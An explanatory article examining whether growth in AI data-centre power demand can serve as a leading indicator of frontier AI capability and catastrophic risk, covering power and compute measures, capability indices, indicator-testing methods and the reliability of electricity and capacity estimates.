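# Data-centre power demand as an indicator of frontier AI progress and catastrophic risk

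## The claim and the terms it rests on

Data-centre power demand is the rate at which buildings full of computer servers draw electricity. The power drawn by data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems is growing fast. In *AI energy use*, the research institute Epoch AI put their total capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Some forecasters read this growth as an early sign of more capable and more dangerous AI. In its simplest form, the claim is that when the power supply to AI data centres rises fast, better AI models will follow, and with them a higher chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

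People want such a signal because AI companies disclose little about how they train their models. Even when a company invites outsiders to inspect its work, the public may not see everything they find. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access, then redacted parts of the public report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quoted METR's acknowledgement that the redacted parts included some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. He also quoted Peter Wildeford's reminder that companies have unreleased models more powerful than those available to the public.

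Power stations, substations and cooling equipment are outdoors and need permits. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, combines satellite images with permit data, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Someone who spots the earthworks may therefore know about a data centre a year or more before it starts running, but the claim is about the models rather than the building.

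### Power, electricity and compute

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment. Large data centres draw megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Electricity consumption is power added up over time, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, 1,000 GWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days consumes 216 GWh (100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days). At half load, the site would consume half as much electricity, though its capacity would be unchanged.

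IT power capacity is the most power that a data centre's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. The whole facility needs more than this, and the chips alone need less. Epoch AI calculates the whole facility's power by multiplying the power of its AI chips by 2.5 to account for networking, cooling, power distribution and other infrastructure.

Compute is the amount of calculation done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Analysts often express a stock of mixed AI chips as H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Companies use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Both can happen in the same building, and the total on the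 electricity meter does not separate them.

A short formula connects power to compute:

compute = chip power × time × hardware energy efficiency × utilisation

Hardware energy efficiency is the peak FLOP per second that a chip delivers for each watt, and utilisation is the share of that peak that the software achieves. Compute can grow faster than power when either one rises. Epoch AI found that the compute behind frontier training runs had historically grown 4 to 5 times a year, while their power demand grew 2.2 times a year. Better chips explain part of the difference, since their energy efficiency has improved by roughly 40% a year. Longer training runs also reduce the power needed, because they spread the same compute over more days.

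Models improve through algorithmic progress as well as through more compute. Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute over time to reach a given capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year.

### Two measures of capability

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the term depends on some way of ranking models. A benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, can rank the best models only until they all score close to 100%.

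The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

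A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises from there as capability increases. Epoch's researchers fit all these numbers together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when they add results for other models.

The ECI scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch warns that a model can get a higher ECI than it deserves if its developer tunes it to particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

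METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to picture. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which the researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fit a curve of almost the same form as Epoch's:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' results, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by timing how long it takes a human. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

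A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long a model can work alone. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are less messy than most paid work because a program can score them.

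The test set has few long tasks, which limits how high the measurement can go. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, as Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 of them took a human eight hours or longer. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks. METR released an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. It is safest to read a value above 16 hours from the 1.1 set as a sign that the model had passed the range those tasks could measure.

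Comparisons with power demand mostly use the growth rate of the time horizon, which has proved more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI systems as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and much harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.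 According to Epoch, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched.

### Leading indicators and their relatives

A leading indicator is a data series that regularly changes before the thing of interest does. Several other relations resemble this one, and each has an everyday example involving rain.

- Leading indicator: a barometer falls some hours before the rain arrives.
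- Coincident indicator: umbrellas go up while it rains.
- Lagging indicator: the river rises after the rain has fallen.
- Proxy: the width of tree rings stands in for rainfall in centuries when nobody kept a rain gauge.
- Cause: moist air cools as it climbs a mountainside, and rain results.
- Limit: no more rain can fall than the moisture available allows, and a humid day may still stay dry.

One series can be several of these at once, but being one does not make it another. A falling barometer precedes rain but does not cause it. Tree rings are a useful record of past climate, though they form too late to give warning. A limit gives information about the outcome only when it binds. If chips or money ran short before electricity did, extra power would sit unused and its growth would indicate little about AI.

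The label also depends on which event and which series one picks. A building permit, a live grid connection and a year's electricity consumption belong to separate series and come at different times for the same site. A grid connection might come well before a model's release but well after the investment decision that led to both.

### How economists test an indicator

Economists have long sorted leading series from lagging ones because governments want warning of recessions. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described an ideal indicator: half a century of data, a constant lead of three months, or preferably six, before each recovery, and no erratic movements. No real series meets that standard, so Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, graded 122 imperfect ones, giving each up to 100 points on each of six tests and averaging the results.

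- Economic significance: does the series measure an activity with a key role in the business cycle, for reasons that economists understand? Moore and Shiskin called this the sine qua non.
- Statistical adequacy: do the figures come from actual reports by those involved, with good coverage, a known error and a method that stays comparable over the years?
- Conformity: has the series risen in expansions and fallen in contractions, without extra swings that would have raised false alarms?
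- Timing: has it turned at a consistent interval before, with or after the economy?
- Smoothness: does a change of direction mean something, or is it usually noise?
- Currency, or prompt availability: do the figures arrive in time to be of use?

Under the timing test, a series counts as leading if its median lead over the turning points of the economy is two months or more and the leads are too frequent to be plausibly due to chance. The rule for lagging series is the same, with lags in place of leads. A series that fails both tests but usually turns within three months before or after the economy counts as roughly coincident. Moore and Shiskin gave no extra points for a longer lead. They thought a lead of thirty months might come too early for policy and one of three months too late, and that consistency mattered more than length.

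Two of Moore and Shiskin's examples bear on any series with a short record. The unemployment rate of married men began to rise an average of 15 months before business peaks, but that average came from just two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The rate for all workers, which had a much longer record, suggested a typical lead nearer to 4 months. In the second example, growth in the money supply reached its low in December 1959. Moore and Shiskin matched this with the economy's low of February 1961, a lead of 14 months. But the upturn in money growth also came before the economy turned down in May 1960. With leads that long, an analyst can't be sure whether a series moves with the economy or against it.

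Moore and Shiskin's plan needs a change before it can be applied to AI. They designed it for an economy that goes up and down, and expressly excluded studies of long-term growth. AI's power demand and capability have both been rising, and two series that only rise will move in the same direction whether or not they are linked. The nearest equivalent of a turning point is a change in growth rate, so the test becomes whether power growth speeds up or slows down before capability growth does the same.

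### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the reading of power growth as a warning of catastrophe has five premises.

1. Power growth reflects compute growth. When AI data centres gain power they gain computing, at an exchange rate that analysts can estimate.
2. The compute goes to frontier AI. Enough of it trains or runs the most capable models, as opposed to older models, smaller ones or other work.
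3. More compute yields more capability. Developers who have more of it produce better models than they would have produced otherwise.
4. Power moves first. Changes in power come before the matching changes in capability, by an interval that is long enough to use and fairly regular.
5. More capability means more catastrophic risk. Better models raise the chance of catastrophe even after allowing for the safeguards that come with them.

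Each premise can be more or less true, and the doubts compound. If each of the five had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

People also use parts of the argument separately. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, reports one sceptical response to METR's study of Anthropic, which was that the company's growth in capability seemed to come from even faster growth in its spending on compute. That response relies on the third premise but not on any claim about electricity or catastrophe. The table lists what someone would need to draw various conclusions from a rise in AI data-centre power.

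| Conclusion from a rise in power | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| AI data centres have more computing than a year ago | 1 |
| Frontier developers have more computing than a year ago | 1, 2 |
| The best models are better than a year ago | 1, 2, 3 |
| The best models will soon be better than they are now | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Catastrophic risk is higher than a year ago | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Catastrophic risk is about to rise | all five |

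Only the last of these is the full claim. In the four conclusions that compare the present with a year ago, power serves as a proxy, so timing hardly matters. Someone planning an electricity grid needs none of the premises, because they are interested in power demand itself.

The idea that a shortage of electricity will hold AI back needs a different argument. Its supporters have to show that developers cannot get much more compute without more power, and that power runs short before chips or money do. The five premises are also not enough to show that a slowdown in power growth is reassuring, because they only link more power to more capability. Algorithmic progress or more efficient chips could still improve models without more power.

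## Which electricity figure is meant, and how well it is known

Testing the first premise, that power growth reflects compute growth, requires a power figure, and news reports give conflicting ones. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a story by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber on the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026*, gives the capacity of the world's data centres as both 17 GW and 120 GW. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the 17 GW is the capacity of 93 purpose-built AI sites that the agency tracks. The 120 GW covers data centres of every kind. The two outlets also differ over an 18-fold rise since 2020. TRT Haber applies it to yearly shipments of AI servers, and Asianet Newsable applies it to the number in service.

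Most of the confusion is between five quantities:

- the electricity that all data centres consume, in TWh a year
- the part of that electricity that AI uses, also in TWh a year
- installed capacity, the most power that finished sites can draw, in GW
- capacity under construction, in GW
- requests for grid connection, the power that developers have asked utilities to reserve, in GW

### Electricity consumed by all data centres

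The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*, which relays the agency's April 2026 release, reports this as a 17% rise in a year when world electricity demand grew 3%. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produces an estimate funded by the Department of Energy (DOE). The 2025 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts consumption at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity.

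Neither total is a sum of meter readings. The Berkeley researchers work upwards from sales of equipment:

1. They buy estimates of how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year from market-research firms.
2. They assume a lifetime for each type of server, five years for those with AI chips, which gives the number in service.
3. They estimate the average power of each type.
4. They multiply power by numbers, add storage and networking equipment, and scale the result up for cooling and electrical losses. The scaling factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses.

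The third step uses a weighted average:

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation here means a server's average workload over a year, as a share of its maximum. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI server rated at 10 kW draws the full 10 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. It would average 8.4 kW at the 80% utilisation the researchers assume for training, and 3.6 kW at the 20% they assume for inference in 2030.

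These figures are published late. The Berkeley update came out in June 2026, but its last historical year is 2024. The IEA had a number for 2025 by April 2026, which is quick for an annual total but still too slow to show a change of pace within the year.

The main estimates for past years now roughly agree. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, compared the three he trusts most, from Berkeley Lab, the IEA and EPRI, a research institute of the US power industry. For the United States in 2024, the IEA estimates 183 TWh and EPRI 177 to 192. Mytton's standard is strict, and his 2022 review of 258 older estimates found only two reliable sources. But he notes that the IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the rest of the world, so the agreement between those two is not independent confirmation. If the chip shipment figures behind that method are wrong, both totals may be wrong in the same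 direction. Berkeley Lab has already had to lower its 2023 figure, from 176 TWh in its previous edition to an implied 168 or so in the new one, mainly because market researchers cut their count of AI chips shipped and the lab changed its assumptions about inference.

The definition of a data centre can matter more than such errors. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) notes that Berkeley Lab's total includes telephone-network sites and small firms' server rooms as well as the cloud companies' "hyperscale" buildings. A Harvard-led study of 403 American data centres arrived at about 82 TWh a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). That is well under half of the Berkeley total, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they cover different sets of facilities.

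Total data-centre electricity use is a weak sign of frontier AI, because data centres do so much else. Fortune's headline example is Oregon, where data centres' share of the state's electricity rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade. That decade began years before ChatGPT, so the early part of the rise mostly reflected ordinary cloud computing rather than better AI models.

### The part that AI uses

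The IEA estimates that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by about 50% in 2025, roughly three times as fast as total data-centre consumption. The IEA classifies consumption by building and Berkeley Lab by server, so an AI server in an ordinary data centre counts as AI in Berkeley Lab's figures but may not in the IEA's. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that AI servers will use 55% of all US data-centre electricity in 2030, not counting the electricity used to cool them.

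This part is less certain than the whole because its inputs are the least known. Custom AI chips, such as Google's, made up 27% of the roughly seven million AI chips shipped in 2024. Their designers rarely disclose how many they install, and the shipment data do not show where the chips went. Smith and colleagues assume they all went to the United States, but note that Google also rents out its chips from data centres in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

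The utilisation estimates come mostly from experts. In the 2024 edition, the researchers assumed 40% for inference. Several experts then said this was much too high, because operators must buy enough servers for the busiest hour, which leaves many underused the rest of the time. The new edition uses a figure that reaches only 20% by 2030, and the researchers still have no measured data to check it against. Experts also disagreed about idle power. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory gave 20% of the rated maximum, but some in the industry thought 50% was possible in practice, because operators keep servers ready to respond so that users don't have to wait.

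When the researchers raised both numbers for inference to 30%, projected US data-centre consumption in 2030 rose from 649 TWh to 782 TWh, a fifth more electricity for the same machines. Varying all the inputs at once gave a range of 521 to 843 TWh. In the example above, raising the two inference numbers to 30% would take the server from 3.6 kW to 5.1 kW. AI electricity use can thus rise because existing chips work harder or idle less efficiently, without any new chips being added.

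Less than half of this electricity goes into making new models. Using information from one of the market-research firms, Smith and colleagues estimate that training accounted for about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will account for roughly 20% in 2030.

### The first official count

Better data may come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistics agency. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, has said that the agency lacks visibility into the sector (Reuters, *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*). In an earlier attempt in 2024, the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but it halted the survey after two companies sued.

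In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that run data centres (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, for every site with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. About 1,400 respondents would file once a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). The notice leaves open whether responses would be mandatory. The proposal still needs federal approval, and public comments close on 26 January 2027. By late November Voltgrid News had found no published results from the pilots.

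Congress may add to this. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a bill that would make the EIA include computing sites in Form 861, its existing return for electricity companies. The report gives 1 December as the date the bill passed.

A count of actual consumption would show whether the Berkeley model is about right, but it would be less useful for tracking frontier AI. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, to protect companies' confidentiality, and readers could not tell from a national total that one developer had doubled its computing.

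### Installed capacity, and how to estimate it from above

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 GW of installed capacity worldwide in late 2025. It extrapolated this figure from the power of the chips, which it found to be about 40% of a site's total. The IEA's later figure of 17 GW is lower because it covers only 93 large sites.

For individual sites, Epoch AI has a more direct method, which works as follows.

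1. Find the site. Researchers start from company announcements, news stories and local gossip on social media, then search satellite images. A newspaper report that Amazon was building in Mississippi led them to a large patch of cleared land in Madison County, and they recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. Check that it is a data centre. A warehouse can look similar, but it lacks the combination of cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of diesel generators for backup, and a substation nearby.
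3. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and count or measure their fans. This takes images with a resolution of about 30 cm.
4. Convert fans to cooling capacity. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
5. Convert cooling to power. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, so the cooling that a building needs reveals the power of its equipment.

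The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its IT equipment. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, is a favourable example of the method. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the cooling system can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power for the whole site, which would be about 284 MW at the grid connection if the peak PUE is 1.2.

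Air-quality permits provide a separate check. Operators normally need one for their diesel generators, which pollute, and it lists the generators' number and size. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's maximum power draw, though less reliably so at the very largest sites. Where a company has disclosed its chips, researchers can also estimate power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, and by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

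Epoch AI reports that true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means between 71 and 140 MW. Where the cooling model's results could be checked against another reference value, they were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers had tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at a new site could be larger. A mistake in the third step can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW for one building, which they rejected as unrealistic for its size. An outsider would find it hard to repeat the exercise because the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes.

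Sites missing from the database leave a larger gap. By 3 December, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the database's coverage from 44% to 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be about 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. The database lacks many sites below 100 MW and most that opened before 2024. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not work on them. Coverage is thinner outside the United States because other countries may not publish permits, and in China a roof often hides the substation.

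Even a perfect estimate of a data centre's power may not show which company is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, often under secret terms, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site.

Coverage also changes, which can mislead anyone who uses the database to measure growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes an initial database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. A later count by Epoch AI has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Much of that increase came from adding sites to the database. Measuring growth fairly requires following the same sites over time or using the worldwide estimate from chip sales.

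### Why capacity differs from actual draw

Installed capacity is the most power data centres can draw, and they usually draw much less. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 consumption works out to an average of about 55 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. That is less than half of the 120 GW of capacity the agency reports, though part of the difference is due to growth between the dates of the two figures.

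Some of the gap exists because servers rarely all run at full power at the same time, and inference servers are busy mainly when people are awake. More of it comes from the electrical design. Operators pay for redundant supplies so that a site can keep running when a transformer fails or needs maintenance, and they leave a margin for hot days. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use only about 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, but they describe this figure as poorly documented.

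A megawatt figure can therefore refer to different things at the same site. Suppose the IT equipment can draw 100 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.3, the whole facility can draw 130 MW. Its grid connection may be larger still, and its average metered draw might be 70 MW. Comparing one company's grid connection with another's IT power could make the first company look twice as large when both have the same computers.

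Capacity is in one respect more useful than consumption for tracking AI, because a developer's chips limit the compute it could use next month, even if they are idle today. Consumption is closer to the compute the developer actually used, but hardly anyone outside the company can see it for individual sites.

### Capacity under construction

Satellite images also show data centres still under construction. The IEA expects its 93 AI sites to reach about 50 GW when complete, of which some 33 GW was still to be built in September 2026. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so in practice its data extend only two or three years ahead.

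Sites open in stages, and a developer may fill the first building with chips before work on the last has begun. The total under construction therefore doesn't show when any of it will open. Among the sites in Epoch AI's first release, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 year to 3.6 years. Plans also change. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and a building may not end up the size its permit specifies.

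Cleared land and steel frames are much better evidence than an announcement, because someone has paid for them. But servers and networking cost more than the building. In Epoch AI's model, they account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt of IT power. A developer with a finished but empty shell has not yet installed this equipment, and may not have committed to buying it.

### Why connection requests overstate demand

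Before a large site can draw power from the grid, its developer must apply to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether the lines can carry the load. These applications provide the earliest of the five figures and by far the largest. In Texas, large users had asked for about 474 GW in 2026, most of it for data centres. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that all US data centres together will need 148 GW of connections in 2030, less than a third of the amount requested in Texas alone.

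Duplicate applications account for part of the excess. Someone who wants one data centre can apply in several places and build wherever they get a connection first. Each grid operator counts the full amount and cannot easily tell that others have counted the same project. Other applications are speculative. A landowner or small developer with no chips and no tenant applies for power because a grid connection makes the site more valuable.

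Even for genuine projects, developers request more grid capacity than they will use. A data centre that will average 250 MW at 50% utilisation needs a 500 MW connection. If the developer applies for that connection in three places, the requests add 1,500 MW to the queues, six times the eventual average draw.

The overstatement can also distort the growth rate, because it isn't constant. Longer waits give developers more reason to hedge with extra applications, so the queue can grow fastest when the grid is most congested, even if nobody has decided to build more computing.

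Nobody knows how far to discount planned capacity. The IEA, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, expects that "not all this prospective capacity will be built" in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia. EPRI estimates consumption from project lists by assuming how many projects will be finished and how much of their capacity they will use. Its range for the United States in 2030 is 383 to 793 TWh. Mytton describes this sort of estimate as a map of where developers want the grid to expand.

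Regulators have begun to ask for firmer figures. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reported that DOE had stressed to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the value of continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. FERC oversees PJM, the largest American grid operator. According to 商傳媒, FERC has also approved a register of customers that use 50 MW or more.

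The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data-centre projects. It got answers for 95% of the projects, but by 3 December the developers of only six were willing to make theirs public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT was due to present its overall findings on 17 December. These may help to show how many of the projects are serious and how many are speculative, but may not let outsiders check a particular site.

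### Power that never crosses the grid

Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. The utility's meter records only what a site takes from the grid, so statistics on electricity sales miss this "behind-the-meter" power. A data centre with its own turbines may run at full load and barely appear in the grid operator's figures.

The scale is uncertain, partly because counts can mix planned plants with working ones. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites Cleanview's count of at least 46 data centres, totalling 56 GW, that "are using" the approach. That would be almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for all AI data centres worldwide at the end of 2025, so most of it must still be planned. In August 2026 the IEA counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to American data centres,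 according to TRT Haber, but it had warned in April that many on-site projects were at an early stage.

The gap affects figures that start from grid data, which can err in either direction. A site that has applied for a connection and built turbines while it waits is listed in the queue as future demand, although it may already be running at full power. Berkeley Lab avoids this problem by counting servers, which use the same electricity whoever generates it. Epoch AI can find turbines in satellite images and air-quality permits, as at Abilene.

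### How the five figures compare

The table gives each quantity scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), which are rough judgements based on the evidence above. Promptness is how early the figure is available relative to the computing, accuracy is how well it measures what its name implies, and closeness is how directly it concerns the developers of the best models.

| Quantity | Promptness | Accuracy | Closeness to frontier AI |
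|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumed by all data centres | 2: four to eighteen months after the year ends | 4: main US estimates within about 10%, with shared inputs | 1: mostly other computing |
| Electricity used by AI | 2: same delay | 2: utilisation and custom chips poorly known | 3: includes older and smaller models |
| Installed AI capacity | 4: within months of opening | 3: single sites usually within a factor of 1.4, world coverage uncertain | 4: large sites visible, tenants often secret |
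| AI capacity under construction | 5: up to two or three years ahead | 2: buildings visible, dates and final size uncertain | 3: future tenants and chips less certain |
| Requests for grid connection | 5: often before construction | 1: duplicates, speculation and spare margin | 1: many applicants have no link to a developer |

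## How much frontier AI computing a megawatt stands for

Of the five figures, installed capacity comes closest to the computing that AI developers have, so it is the fairest one for testing the first two premises. A megawatt supports over three times as much computing at some sites as at others, and the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's total, so installed capacity does not translate directly into frontier compute.

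### From megawatts to a training run

The earlier formula started from the power of the chips alone. Estimates for whole sites usually give IT power instead, so a version for IT power is more convenient:

compute done = IT power × peak FLOP per second per watt × utilisation × time

The efficiency term now means peak speed per watt of IT power. The formula is true by definition, but people can still enter the wrong numbers. A large training run of 10^27 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips can serve as an example.

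1. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training.
2. If the software achieves 40% of that peak, each chip does about 396 trillion.
3. The run then takes about 700 million chip-hours.
4. Each chip accounts for about 1.4 kW of IT power, so the run uses about 980 GWh.
5. Over 100 days, that is a steady 410 MW for about 290,000 chips.

The 1.4 kW comes from Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. For February 2025, Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 278 MW, and a companion analysis estimates its computing at 200,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the H100 chip alone at 700 W, so about half of the 1.4 kW goes to other equipment. The 1.4 kW excludes cooling. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a site running the 410 MW job above would need about 570 MW from the grid or its own turbines.

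An outside observer, using satellite images for example, can't see what share of peak speed the software achieves or which number format it uses. If the software achieved only 30% of peak, the same run would take a third more energy than estimated. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the run could take half the estimated energy. The 980 GWh estimate is also somewhat high because it assumes that the equipment draws its full rated power for all 100 days.

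### What a megawatt buys at five sites

The table shows the same calculation for five sites, using Epoch AI's estimates of power and computing. The last column gives the energy the 10^27 FLOP run would use on each site's chips at 40% utilisation.

| Site and date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Energy for the run (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | 237 | 80,000 | 340 | 2,100 |
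| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 278 | 200,000 | 720 | 980 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, March 2026 | 910 | 690,000 | 760 | 930 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | 600 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 1,500 |

Most such comparisons cannot be used to test whether power is a good guide to computing, because the method assumes that it is. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing from power, using the efficiency of the chips that each company mostly buys. The compute figure in the Google row therefore depends on which of Google's own chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI assumes are in the building, and even a good satellite image would not correct a wrong assumption.

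Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, is a better test. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose required filing to investors lists processors and power separately. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and 210 MW of server power. A second cluster added 110,000 of the newer GB300 processors and 220 MW, and the next phase at least 220,000 more with over 400 MW. Epoch AI's researchers also looked at the site from outside and found cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and turbines for about 900 MW, both within about 10% of their final estimate of 946 MW. An outsider who knew the type of chip could therefore have estimated the computing from the power fairly well.

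Ranking data centres by power can give the wrong order for computing unless the type of chip is taken into account. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW at Colossus 2. In the same month, Epoch AI described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre by computing. Much of New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

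### How fast the exchange rate improves

Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, or grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every 7 months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Better chips therefore account for growth of about 1.4 times a year (3.3 divided by 2.3), which agrees with the 40% yearly improvement in hardware energy efficiency that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in record computing comes from more power and 30% from more computing per watt.

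The same pattern goes back further. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives a doubling time of 13 months for their power. Those rates imply that performance per watt rose by about a third each year.

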